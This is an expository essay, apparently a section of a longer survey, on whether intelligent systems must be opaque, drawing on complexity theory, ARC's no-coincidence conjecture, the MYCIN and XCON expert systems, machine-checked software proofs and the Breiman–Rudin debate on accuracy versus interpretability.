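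Hendrycks and Hiscott have a better objection that doesn't depend on any theorem. Compression keeps the general pattern but loses the edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer. Those are often the cases in which a system does harm. An explanation that covers 99% of a model's behaviour may be nearly useless to someone worried about the other 1%. People can sometimes deal with this by adding exceptions to a rule, as a grammar book lists irregular verbs, but that works only if the exceptions are few or follow patterns of their own. Researchers have to examine large models to find out whether that is true of them.

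Hendrycks and Hiscott still want researchers to try to understand models, but starting from patterns across many neurons, much as meteorologists study weather without tracing every molecule in the atmosphere. Descriptions of these patterns leave out detail, so the edge-case objection applies to them too.

### Prediction needs complexity

One theorem does connect ability with complexity. Shane Legg proved it in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), which considers endless sequences of 0s and 1s that some program can generate. A predictor reads the sequence so far and guesses the next digit, and it has learned the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg showed that a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n.

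For any predictor, the proof constructs a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of what the predictor guesses, so the predictor gets every digit wrong. The sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor, because a program can generate it by running the predictor and flipping each answer. Every simple predictor therefore fails on some simple sequence, and only a complex predictor can learn all sequences up to a high level of complexity.

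A predictor can be as powerful and complex as we like and still be understandable to a person, as Legg's own construction shows. He describes a predictor that can learn every sequence up to complexity n and is barely more complex than it has to be. It contains a number, h, which is how many programs of length n or less go on producing digits forever. To predict the next digit, it runs all programs of length n or less side by side until h of them have produced enough digits. It then finds one whose output matches the sequence so far and copies that program's next digit. This description stays the same length however large n is, because nearly all the predictor's complexity is in h, which takes about n bits to write down.

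Legg's second theorem is that, above some threshold for n, nobody can prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence up to complexity n, even if it does. If such a proof existed, a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found one, and then print the predictor that the proof was about. That program would be a short description of the predictor, but the first theorem rules out a short description.

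Legg estimated that the threshold is around n = 1,000. A thousand bits is 125 bytes, about as much as a short text message, so the difficulty doesn't come from networks being too large to read. Verification fails even though the explanation is complete. Legg could prove that his recipe works with the right value of h, but when n is large, nobody can prove that a particular number is the right value.

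Legg modelled this proof on a theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which also limits what anyone can prove about opacity. In any consistent system of axioms, there is a length beyond which nobody can prove that a particular object has no shorter description. So even if von Neumann was right that the wiring of the visual brain is the simplest definition of what it does, nobody could prove this of a given brain if the description was longer than that limit. The count of terabyte files shows that almost all long files are incompressible, but nobody can prove that a particular long file is one of them.

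The sequences that force a predictor to be complex are also very unusual. Legg showed that one short predictor eventually learns every sequence for which some program can produce the nth digit in fewer than 2^n steps, once n is large enough. Any sequence that a real computer could keep producing for long is well within that limit. The short predictor would be too slow to be practical, and Legg points out that a version of his first theorem still holds when complexity includes computing time. A predictor that can learn everything has to be long, slow or both. But people have general intelligence even though they can't learn every sequence, so it is unclear why a machine would need to.

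### All programs and one network

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits inspection but does not rule it out altogether. It applies to any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack, such as sometimes printing the word "husky". No single procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it has the property.

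Such a procedure could be used to determine, for every program, whether it ever stops, which Turing had already proved impossible. Suppose someone had a perfect detector of programs that print "husky". They could take any program, suppress its output and add an instruction to print "husky" when it finished. The detector would then reveal whether the original program stops.

Rice's theorem rules out an inspector that works on all programs, but people who study a network only need to understand that network. They can use facts about it that don't hold for programs in general, as programmers often do when they prove things about particular programs. For example, InceptionV1 always stops after the same number of steps, and there are only finitely many digital photographs of a given size, so someone with unlimited time could answer any question about its outputs by running it on all of them. The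 theorem also applies equally to unintelligent programs, so it can't show that intelligence makes a program hard to inspect.

Nobody has unlimited time, so results about how long inspection takes are more relevant. A network with only 100 neurons has 2^100, or about 10^30, groups of neurons that might be the circuit for some task. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied whether any method could avoid searching through them. They proved that many questions about circuits in simple layered networks are NP-hard or worse. For an NP-hard problem, every known method takes time that grows extremely fast with the size of the problem, at least in the worst cases, and most computer scientists believe that no method can avoid this. Many of the questions remain hard even if an approximate answer will do.

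These results are also about all networks of a certain kind, including any built to defeat an inspector, so they don't establish that trained networks are among the hard cases. Airlines schedule their crews every day, even though crew scheduling is NP-hard in general, because real schedules have structure that the worst cases lack. Trained networks may have helpful structure too, but proving it would take a mathematical description of what training tends to produce, and nobody has one. Adolfi and colleagues also proved that some more modest questions about circuits are tractable.

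In practice, researchers settle for approximate searches. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search whose computation grows roughly with the square of the number of places it examines in the network, which is manageable. But approximate searches can be less reliable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that one leading method finds markedly different circuits when researchers paraphrase the prompts that define a behaviour. It also mentions work by Hadad and colleagues that certifies whether a given circuit stays faithful to the network under small changes to the input. This checks a circuit that someone has already found, which is a different problem from finding the smallest one.

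### Computation without shortcuts

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur, argues for opacity from both experiments and theory. He calls a process *computationally irreducible* if no method can find its outcome faster than running every step. A planet's orbit is reducible, because astronomers can calculate the planet's position in a thousand years without working through every step in between. Wolfram thinks that many simple programs are irreducible. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), he argues that trained networks get their power from irreducible computation, and that we therefore can't expect a general explanation of how these networks work.

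He tested this on what he calls rule arrays, which are much simpler than neural networks. A rule array is a grid of black and white cells that a computer fills in row by row. One of two rules determines each cell's colour from a few neighbouring cells in the row above. A designer or a training procedure can choose which rule applies at each position, and these choices serve the same function as a neural network's weights. Wolfram trained his arrays by switching the rule at one randomly chosen position at a time and keeping the change unless it made the result worse.

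In one experiment, the goal was a pattern that died out after exactly 50 rows. The procedure found many solutions, and most looked as if they just happened to work. A person can solve the problem by putting a single instance of the second rule in the right place, but random switching normally didn't find that solution. Wolfram also trained arrays to approximate a numerical function, which took 50,000 attempted switches in one case, and to compute logical functions of three inputs. These arrays worked too, but he couldn't identify a mechanism in them either.

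Wolfram infers that people can make machine learning understandable only by restricting it to reducible computation, which would keep it from using "the full power of computation". But he says every irreducible system contains "pockets of computational reducibility", regularities that let people predict some things without running every step. The gas laws are the standard example, since they describe a gas without tracking individual molecules. Wolfram doubts that the pockets in a trained network will necessarily cover what people want to know.

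Wolfram's experiments support a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. For the logical functions, he also engineered arrays by writing each function as a formula and laying it out on the grid. With the formula as a guide, anyone can see how these arrays work. They were considerably larger than the trained ones but computed the same functions, so the trained arrays are messy because of their small size and the search that produced them. The search method also mattered in the 50-row type of problem. When Wolfram started from a uniform array and always made the most helpful switch, he reached a solution slowly and very mechanically. The same approach got stuck on the numerical function. None of these arrays was remotely intelligent, so capability wasn't what made them hard to read.

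Wolfram also concedes that learned systems usually fail when a task is irreducible, because they would have to get every step of a long computation right. He trained a tiny version of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, to continue curves. It continued a sine wave far beyond its training data but failed to do so with a more complicated curve. He thinks machine learning succeeds mainly at "human-like tasks" such as recognising things. If so, those tasks may well have reducible solutions, even if training often finds messier ones.

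Irreducibility also limits prediction rather than explanation. People can't predict an irreducible system's behaviour without running it, but anyone who has a network can run it. People lack an explanation of what its operations accomplish. Olah's team found one for the dog-head circuit, which in Wolfram's terms is a pocket of reducibility.

### When a coincidence needs a reason

Wolfram thinks that trained systems often just happen to work. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI safety, start from the opposite intuition. *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), by ARC's Eric Neyman, builds on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, mathematicians would expect an explanation.

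ARC turned this into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which are circuits of logic gates that let one always recover the input from the output. Suppose that such a circuit has 3n input bits and 3n output bits, and that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the outputs were random, each of these inputs would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,000 such cases. The chance of getting none would be about 1 in 10^445. A circuit with this property must surely have special structure. For instance, a circuit that flips every bit has the property because it turns the final zeros into ones.

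According to the conjecture, there is a fast checking program that takes a circuit and a piece of "advice" about it. For every circuit with the property, some reasonably short advice makes the checker accept, but for 99% of random circuits, no advice does. The advice serves as a reason why the circuit has the property.

A trained network also has a surprising property, in that it does far better on its training data than a random network would. If such properties always have reasons, ARC can hope to explain a network's success completely. The disagreement with Wolfram may arise partly because his arrays' success is much less surprising. A logical function of three inputs has only eight outputs, so an array that behaved randomly would get them all right about once in 256 tries, and a search can easily find one that works for no deeper reason. By contrast, the winning ImageNet entry in 2014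 included the right label among its five guesses for over 93% of the test photographs. Random guesses would have done so for only 0.5%, so luck can't explain the result.

But even if the conjecture were true, it wouldn't refute the opacity claim. A reason would exist, but people might not be able to find it. The advice can be longer than the circuit, as long as its length grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size, so it may not explain the system in the sense of describing it more briefly. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) thinks advice about as long as the circuit would probably be enough. People may also be unable to read the advice. ARC says it wants explanations that a computer can use, for example to estimate how often a network will fail in rare situations, and that people don't need to be able to understand them.

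The conjecture is also far from settled. If the checker had to reject all circuits without the property, instead of 99% of random ones, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists believe is false. ARC suspects that if its weaker version is true, nobody can prove it from the standard axioms of mathematics. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* explores a more pessimistic possibility, that two quite different mechanisms could produce a network's result and no feasible method could tell which one did. For example, a network might predict that a security camera will show a diamond in its case because the diamond will be there, or because someone will have tampered with the camera.

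ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023 and had stopped working on it directly before publishing it. *Competing with sampling* describes a more specific goal that ARC adopted in 2025, to learn more about a network's outputs by analysing the network than by running it on random inputs. Pursuing this goal would directly test whether looking inside a system gives people, or at least their computers, an advantage over running it and watching what it does.

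## Do systems built from written rules stay readable as they grow?

People often assume that hand-written programs are transparent and learned ones are opaque. Yudkowsky and Soares relied on this assumption when they cited Deep Blue as a system that people fully understand, and so did McCarthy when he hoped for a machine that would store its knowledge as sentences. Engineers tested it in the 1970s and 1980s by building expert systems, large programs made of if-then rules that people could read. The records of two such systems, MYCIN and XCON, show what happened when other people tried to learn from the rules or change them.

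### MYCIN and the tetracycline rule

Researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN in the 1970s. The program asked a doctor about a patient with a serious infection, worked out which bacteria might be responsible and recommended antibiotics. Its medical knowledge consisted of several hundred rules that the team had collected from experts. The team wanted the program to explain its advice. Scott, Clancey and colleagues argue in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that people are more likely to accept such a program if it can explain its actions.

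A doctor could type WHY in response to any of MYCIN's questions. In one consultation, the program asked whether the patient was a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The first WHY produced Rule 343, which uses the answer to determine whether the patient is immunosuppressed. The second produced Rule 395, which uses that result to determine whether the patient has received corticosteroids. The third produced Rule 543, which applies when a patient on corticosteroids has bacterial meningitis and the evidence about its cause is only circumstantial. The rule treats these conditions as evidence for *E. coli* (with a strength of 0.4), *Klebsiella* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas*. After the consultation, the doctor could also ask why MYCIN had not used a rule, and it would print the condition that had failed.

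These printouts were accurate, because they showed the same rules that the program ran. But they turned out to be poor teaching material. William Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 article, describes what he learned by building GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. One of the rules was:

"If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline."

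This rule exists because tetracycline accumulates in growing bones and can permanently blacken a child's teeth. MYCIN did not contain this explanation. A student could memorise the rule without it, but could not judge whether a desperately ill child should get the drug anyway.

When Clancey's team asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't, or did so only slowly and tentatively. The steps by which tetracycline blackens teeth are the same for every patient, so a doctor doesn't need to go through them each time. There is also no obvious place for an explanation to stop, since a full account of the tetracycline rule soon gets into the chemistry of how the drug binds to bone.

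MYCIN's strategy also wasn't explicit in its rules. The program tried rules in numerical order, which was the order in which the team had entered them. If it tried Rule 535 before Rule 543, it asked about alcoholism before steroids for no medical reason. The order of conditions within a rule often did reflect an expert's plan, but nobody had recorded the plan. Some conditions looked like medical ones but were there only to prevent silly questions. One rule required the patient to be over 17 and an alcoholic, so that the program wouldn't ask whether a small child drank. The rules' strengths were also ambiguous, because they combined how likely a diagnosis was with how important it was to consider it when choosing a treatment.

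Clancey describes a program that supplied some of the missing reasons. It related each of MYCIN's 40 rules for diagnosing bacterial meningitis to the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For a rule linking alcoholism to one kind of bacterium, the program's explanation was that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and weakens the patient's defences.

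He doubted that MYCIN should reason through these steps when making a diagnosis, because doctors can't observe many of them. Experts usually go straight from the evidence to a conclusion, while a student who always works through the underlying model will be slow. This gives the opacity claim some support, since people seem to become skilled partly by dropping the steps that would explain their answers. But skill doesn't require discarding the reasons, and the meningitis program stored them alongside the rules, where they didn't interfere with diagnosis.

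### XCON's ten thousand rules

XCON was a rule-based program that configured computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation, which let customers choose from a wide range of components. Some orders lacked essential parts or combined parts that didn't work together. Technical editors checked every order by hand, and several attempts to automate the work failed before John McDermott and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built XCON. It corrected orders and worked out where each component should go in the cabinets.

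According to Stephen Polit of Digital in *R1 And Beyond* (1984), the system had about 750 rules when the company received the first version in 1980, about 1,000 when Digital's own staff took over maintenance roughly a year later, and 2,500 when Polit was writing. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) gives a figure of 6,200. Other researchers attribute a figure of more than 10,000 by the end of the decade to Barker and O'Connor's *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (1989).

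Digital found the program hard to maintain from the start. Most engineers in the first maintenance group knew little about AI, and none knew the language McDermott's team had used to write the rules. They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could manage the program alone. Digital later set up a fourteen-week course, followed by a nine-month apprenticeship, to train people to support its expert systems.

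By 1987, about half of XCON's rules were changing every year, which is about 3,100 rules, or roughly twelve every working day. Soloway and colleagues report that XCON performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change. Digital was therefore writing a successor in RIME, a new language it had designed to make maintenance easier.

An XCON rule is readable enough by itself. A University of Auckland text translates into near-English a rule about whether a disc can go into a particular cabinet. The rule's first condition, however, is that the program has reached the stage of mounting options in containers. A comment explains that this condition selects the group of rules that might apply at that point. As in MYCIN, a condition that controls the program sits among conditions about the subject. Yen, Juang and MacGregor, in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, regard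 this as a general problem with large rule-based systems. People usually don't specify what a rule is for, so others find it hard to understand or modify.

Rules also affect each other. A program like XCON keeps a list of facts about the current order, finds a rule whose conditions match them, applies it, and starts again with the changed facts. Changing one rule can therefore alter when another applies. With 750 rules there are about 281,000 pairs that might interact, and with 6,200 there are about 19 million. Most pairs don't interact, but anyone editing a rule has to know which other rules it interacts with.

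The early difficulties reflect the staff's inexperience as much as the program itself. Inexperience is a weaker explanation for 1987, when Digital had worked with XCON for years and it was still getting harder to change. XCON could also handle more kinds of computer than in 1980, so its history fits the weak form of the opacity claim. But Polit describes staff continually updating it to accommodate new options, and much of its growth probably came, like that of a parts catalogue, from having more products to cover.

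### From source to machine code

Conventional software already has the readability that Olah hoped to give trained networks. This is compiler-like transparency, which lets people trace each instruction back to a line of source. Someone could write the tetracycline rule in the language C like this:

`int may_prescribe(int age) { return age >= 8; }`

A compiler for RISC-V processors typically turns this into three instructions. In them, a0 is a slot in the processor that holds the patient's age at the start and the answer at the end.

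| Source | Instruction | Machine code | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `age >= 8` | `slti a0, a0, 8` | `00852513` | Puts 1 in a0 if the age is below 8, and 0 otherwise |
| `age >= 8` | `xori a0, a0, 1` | `00154513` | Swaps 1 and 0 |
| `return` | `ret` | `00008067` | Goes back to the part of the program that needed the answer |

The comparison takes two instructions because RISC-V has an instruction for "less than" but none for "at least". Compilers often merge and rearrange instructions to make a program faster, which makes the instructions harder to match to the source code, but they can also record which source lines the instructions came from. Researchers have also compiled small programs into neural networks.

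In a short program like this one, anyone who knows the notation can say where each instruction came from and what it does. But they can't tell from the program why the age limit is 8. A programmer could add a comment about teeth to explain the limit, but compilers discard comments, so the explanation wouldn't be in the machine code.

Nobody reads all of a large program. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code. A person who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need about a year for every ten million lines, and would have forgotten most of them by the end. Programmers instead look up the part they need and rely on descriptions of the rest.

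### Proofs about software that nobody reads

People can also trust software because of a proof. In 2009, researchers finished proving that the source code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, behaves as a more abstract specification requires. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls what other programs may do. A computer checked every step of the proof. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), this took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, for a kernel with fewer than 10,000 lines of C.

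The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler was correct, so a compiler bug could have invalidated its guarantees for the compiled code. One solution is to verify the compiler, as researchers did for the C compiler CompCert with about three person-years of work. Another is to prove properties of the machine code directly. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes such a proof for a complete program running on Linux. This method doesn't depend on a bug-free compiler and also works on handwritten machine code, so this kind of trust doesn't require readable source code.

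In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported doing this on a much larger scale. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Google's OSS-Fuzz project already tested these libraries by feeding them huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Claude turned the tests into precise statements about every input up to a certain size, then proved those statements.

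*Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) explains that the proofs show 239 of these test programs will finish normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without crashing, misusing memory or failing a built-in check. Testing could not have established this, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

The proofs are too long to read. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the total at about 180 million lines, with around 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions. Reading them all at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take 17 years. The people who wrote the seL4 proof had to understand the kernel in great detail. Here, a language model wrote the proofs and a small checking program confirmed them, and nobody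 needed to understand the libraries in that much detail. Proofs are now also produced this way in mathematics.

The guarantee doesn't cover whether a library's output is correct, so a library that turned every photograph upside down could still satisfy it. It also doesn't cover larger inputs or parts of a library that the tests never reach. It holds only if real machines behave like the mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux that the proofs use. The same library compiled for x86 processors, which Leip notes are much more widely used, would need another proof. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved a stronger result, that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows its published specification.

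Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, warns that people mean very different things by "formally verified", and that verified systems can still have bugs. For example, it would be easy to prove that the tetracycline function returns 0 for every age below 8, but 8 might be the wrong age. Clancey's *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) quotes the rule with a limit of 7, and a person has to know about children's teeth to choose between the two.

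Proofs are also of limited help with the abilities that make people call a system intelligent, because a proof needs a complete statement of what it is meant to establish. Engineers can say exactly what it means for a program not to crash, but nobody has managed to say exactly what makes a photograph a picture of a husky. Von Neumann described the same difficulty with triangles. Engineers can prove narrower things about a dog classifier, such as that changing a few pixels of a given photograph won't change its answer.

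MYCIN and XCON were hard to understand even though neither program had learned its rules from data and neither was generally intelligent. The opacity of a trained network is therefore not enough to show that intelligence causes opacity. Like those programs, networks are large and have no record of why their parts are there. But Digital's staff could change thousands of XCON's rules a year because each one was about something they could name, such as a disc or a cabinet. The weights in a network have no such labels, so researchers have to work out what they do before they can make similar changes.

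## Does an understandable model have to be less accurate?

An understandable model isn't always less accurate. Readable models often do about as well as opaque ones at predicting an uncertain outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, from a table of meaningful variables. But for photographs, sound and text, large neural networks are the most accurate, and no model that people can read in full comes close.

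Many researchers nevertheless treat the trade-off between accuracy and readability as a general law. Such a law would support the weak form of the opacity claim, because accuracy on a task is one kind of capability.

### Breiman's trees and forests

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, made the best-known case for a trade-off between accuracy and understandability. He had been a consultant for thirteen years before joining Berkeley's statistics department, and he thought his colleagues relied on the wrong kind of model. He estimated that 98% of statisticians assumed a fairly simple equation had produced their data, and then estimated the numbers in it. The other 2%, including Breiman, treated the process that produced the data as a black box and judged a model by how well it predicted new cases.

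One of Breiman's own methods was the decision tree, in which the answers to a series of questions about a case lead to a prediction at the end of a branch. He once showed a group of Colorado judges a tree that predicted how long criminal cases would take. One question was whether the case came from District N, where delays were longer. As Breiman left, he heard one judge tell another that he had known the people in District N "were dragging their feet".

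Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. He got better predictions from a random forest, a collection of perhaps 100 trees that vote on each case. Random choices during training make the trees differ, so their mistakes partly cancel out. If three trees are each independently wrong on 20% of cases, their majority vote is wrong on only 10.4%. Real trees learn from much the same data and share some of their mistakes, so voting helps less than it does in this example. Breiman gave forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. As with XCON's rules, a person can read any one tree but can't easily work out what the trees do together.

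He compared the two methods on ten data sets:

| Data set | Variables | Classes | Error of single tree (%) | Error of forest (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breast cancer | 9 | 2 | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| Ionosphere | 34 | 2 | 11.2 | 5.5 |
| Diabetes | 8 | 2 | 25.3 | 24.2 |
| Glass | 9 | 6 | 30.4 | 22.0 |
| Soybean | 35 | 19 | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| Letters | 16 | 26 | 12.4 | 3.4 |
| Satellite | 36 | 6 | 14.8 | 8.6 |
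| Shuttle | 9 | 7 | 0.062 | 0.007 |
| DNA | 60 | 3 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| Digits | 256 | 10 | 17.1 | 6.2 |

The forest was more accurate on every dataset, but the size of its advantage varied widely. On the diabetes data, it classified about eight more of the 768 patients correctly. On the letters data, the single tree got about 620 of 5,000 test cases wrong and the forest about 170. On the shuttle data, the tree made nine mistakes in 14,500 cases and the forest made one, so the large ratio between their error rates reflects a difference of only eight cases.

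Breiman concluded that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods". He called this the Occam dilemma, after the principle that simpler explanations are better. He advised people to aim for accuracy first and then try to understand why the model works, so he did not think complex models had to remain mysterious.

His figures are good evidence that forests were more accurate than the trees he grew, but he graded interpretability by his own judgement. A tree's grade should also depend on its variables. Judges can discuss a question about District N, but each variable in the digits data is the brightness of one pixel, and a question about that means little to anyone.

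The comparison also includes only one readable method, an algorithm called CART that Breiman and his colleagues had published in 1984. CART chooses the question that helps most at each step and never revises its earlier choices. It can therefore miss questions that are useful only in combination. Suppose that a machine fails when exactly one of two switches is on, and that all four settings are equally common. Knowing the position of only one switch doesn't help predict whether the machine will fail, so CART has no basis for starting with either, even though a tree that uses both is always right.

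### A chart without data

In 2016, the US defence research agency DARPA started a programme to make AI systems easier to explain. DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), asserted an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability, without citing any measurements of it. The next day, the programme's manager, Gunning (2016), gave prospective applicants a slide presentation, also titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, with a chart of methods by accuracy and explainability. The chart showed deep learning as the most accurate and least explainable, decision trees as the reverse, and methods such as random forests in between.

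Others have copied this chart widely, but it was not based on measurements. Neither axis had a scale, and the slides labelled explainability "notional". Gunning and Aha reprinted the chart in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* in 2019 and again described it as notional. DARPA meant the chart to show the methods of the day, not a trade-off that researchers had to accept, and it funded eleven teams to develop methods that would be easier to explain and still perform well.

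DARPA did offer a historical argument. Early systems based on logic could print out the steps of their reasoning, as MYCIN did, but they cost too much to build and handled the complexity of the real world poorly. The methods that replaced them worked better and were harder to explain. This is a fair summary, but the newer methods also had far more data and computing power, so the history can't show that they had to be opaque to succeed.

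### Three rules and a credit score

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She pointed out that DARPA's chart was not based on data, and questioned whether it would be fair to compare a tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018.

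Her main example from criminal justice is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors into account. An algorithm called CORELS, which searches for the best short list of rules, produced this alternative from data on Broward County, Florida:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
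- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three previous offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

According to Rudin, these rules are as accurate as COMPAS on the Broward County data, with similar rates of false alarms and missed arrests. The short list also gives staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If staff enter each of 130 factors wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

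But COMPAS is a poor test of whether complexity improves accuracy. It is opaque because its formula is a trade secret. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks people could probably interpret it if its owner published the formula. Her stronger evidence is that interpretable methods predict new arrests about as well as standard machine-learning methods, for many types of crime and definitions of reoffending.

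The credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in 2018 that provides a better test. It asked entrants to build a black box that predicted who would default on a loan, and then to explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed just as well as black boxes on this data. She and her colleagues entered one and won a prize. Their model was additive, which means that it gives each variable its own score and adds the scores up:

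score = f₁(income) + f₂(debt) + f₃(late payments) + …

The variables here are only examples. Each f can be a curve, so risk can rise steeply with the first few late payments and then level off. People can plot every curve and see how much each variable contributed to a decision.

Breiman had already heard of a similar result. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) recounts a comment on Breiman's article by Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the same company, then called Fair, Isaac. Hoadley found that models with 27 to 36 variables performed equally well on test data. His scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights that a colleague had built from the same data. Breiman replied that this was an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm.

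Readability can improve accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the nineteenth century. On the same data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. But engineers could read the simpler models and notice when something looked wrong. This led the team to correct the data, which improved its predictions more than any change of algorithm had.

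Rudin also doubts that explaining a black box afterwards is a good substitute for a readable model. One common tool highlights the parts of a photograph that influenced a network's answer. In her example, it highlights nearly the same parts of a dog picture as evidence for a Siberian husky and as evidence for a flute. A person who saw only the highlighting for the husky might think the network had recognised the dog for sensible reasons.

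### Why a simple model might exist

Rudin argues against Breiman using an idea that Breiman himself introduced. He noticed that very different models often predict about equally well, and named this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 variables for an equation, and many of the resulting equations usually have nearly the same error.

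Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned this observation into an argument for simple models. They define the *Rashomon set* as all the models under consideration whose error on the training data is within some tolerance θ of the best:

Rashomon set = { f : error(f) ≤ error(best model) + θ }

If this set is large, they argue, it probably contains a simple model. Suppose there are 100,000 possible models, of which 1,000 are good enough to belong to the set and 526 are simple. If the simple models are a random sample of the 100,000, the chance that at least one of them is good is about 1 − 0.99⁵²⁶, or 99.5%. With only 100 good models, the chance drops to about 41%, and with one it is about 0.5%.

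Semenova and colleagues admit that random sampling is artificial, since nobody chooses simple models that way. The simple models might all lie far from the good ones. Another of their theorems therefore assumes that every good complex model has a simple model close to it, and that similar models have similar errors. A large enough Rashomon set must then contain several simple models. These assumptions are plausible when, for example, a smooth curve closely approximates a slightly wigglier one. But if no simple model comes close to a network that recognises dogs, the theorem doesn't apply. A "simple" model here is also just one from a smaller or less flexible family, and a person might still not be able to understand it.

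They tested part of this picture on 52 public data sets, using decision trees of increasing depth and polynomials of increasing degree. On all 52, the lowest training error fell at first as the models became more complex, then levelled off. We can't tell from this whether the best tree would have matched a forest or a neural network.

Measuring a Rashomon set directly is difficult. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey by Rudin and colleagues, recommends a quick indirect test in which several different kinds of algorithm are run on the same data. If they perform about equally well, the set is probably large and a search for a simple model is more likely to succeed. Breiman's table compares only two related methods, but it suggests that the diabetes data would pass this test more easily than the letter data.

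A drawback of a large Rashomon set is that its models can differ in which variables matter, even if each one is readable. Breiman found that removing a random 2–3% of the training data could give him a quite different tree, with different important variables but almost the same error. A readable model shows how it makes its predictions, but it may still be a poor guide to what causes the outcome.

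### Noisy outcomes and clear ones

In her reply to Breiman, Rudin limits her argument to problems with noisy outcomes, where cases with identical information can turn out differently. Two people may have the same age and criminal record, and only one may be arrested again. No model given only those facts can predict both outcomes correctly. The noise also makes it easy for a complicated model to learn chance patterns in the training data, so people do better by restricting themselves to simpler models, many of which perform about equally well.

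Recognising objects is a less noisy problem, because a photograph of a chair always contains a chair, so a complex model can learn much more. Rudin accepts that extremely complicated networks dominate work on images and language, but argues that they have made little difference to noisy problems.

This distinction explains much of the disagreement with Breiman. The largest gaps in his table, in percentage points, are for letters and digits, where the right answer is usually clear. The smallest gap, apart from the shuttle data, where both methods were almost perfect, is for diabetes, where even the forest was wrong about a quarter of the time. But noise can't explain everything. On the breast cancer data, the forest had half the error of the single tree, and it got about 97% of cases right. Rudin's answer would be that modern algorithms can find much better trees than CART. They search for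 the tree that minimises

error + λ × number of leaves

where the leaves are the ends of the branches and λ is the price of each one. If λ is 0.01, the tree gets another leaf only if that lowers the error by at least one percentage point. Rudin says that computers can now find accurate small trees within minutes, even for large data sets. Her reply doesn't repeat Breiman's comparison with these trees, so it leaves open how much of his gap they would close.

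Rudin's examples show that accurate models don't always have to be complex. They are weaker evidence against the opacity claim. A readable model of reoffending can match complex models partly because the complex models don't predict reoffending very well either. The opacity claim is about general intelligence, which includes abilities such as seeing and using language, where complex networks have a large advantage.

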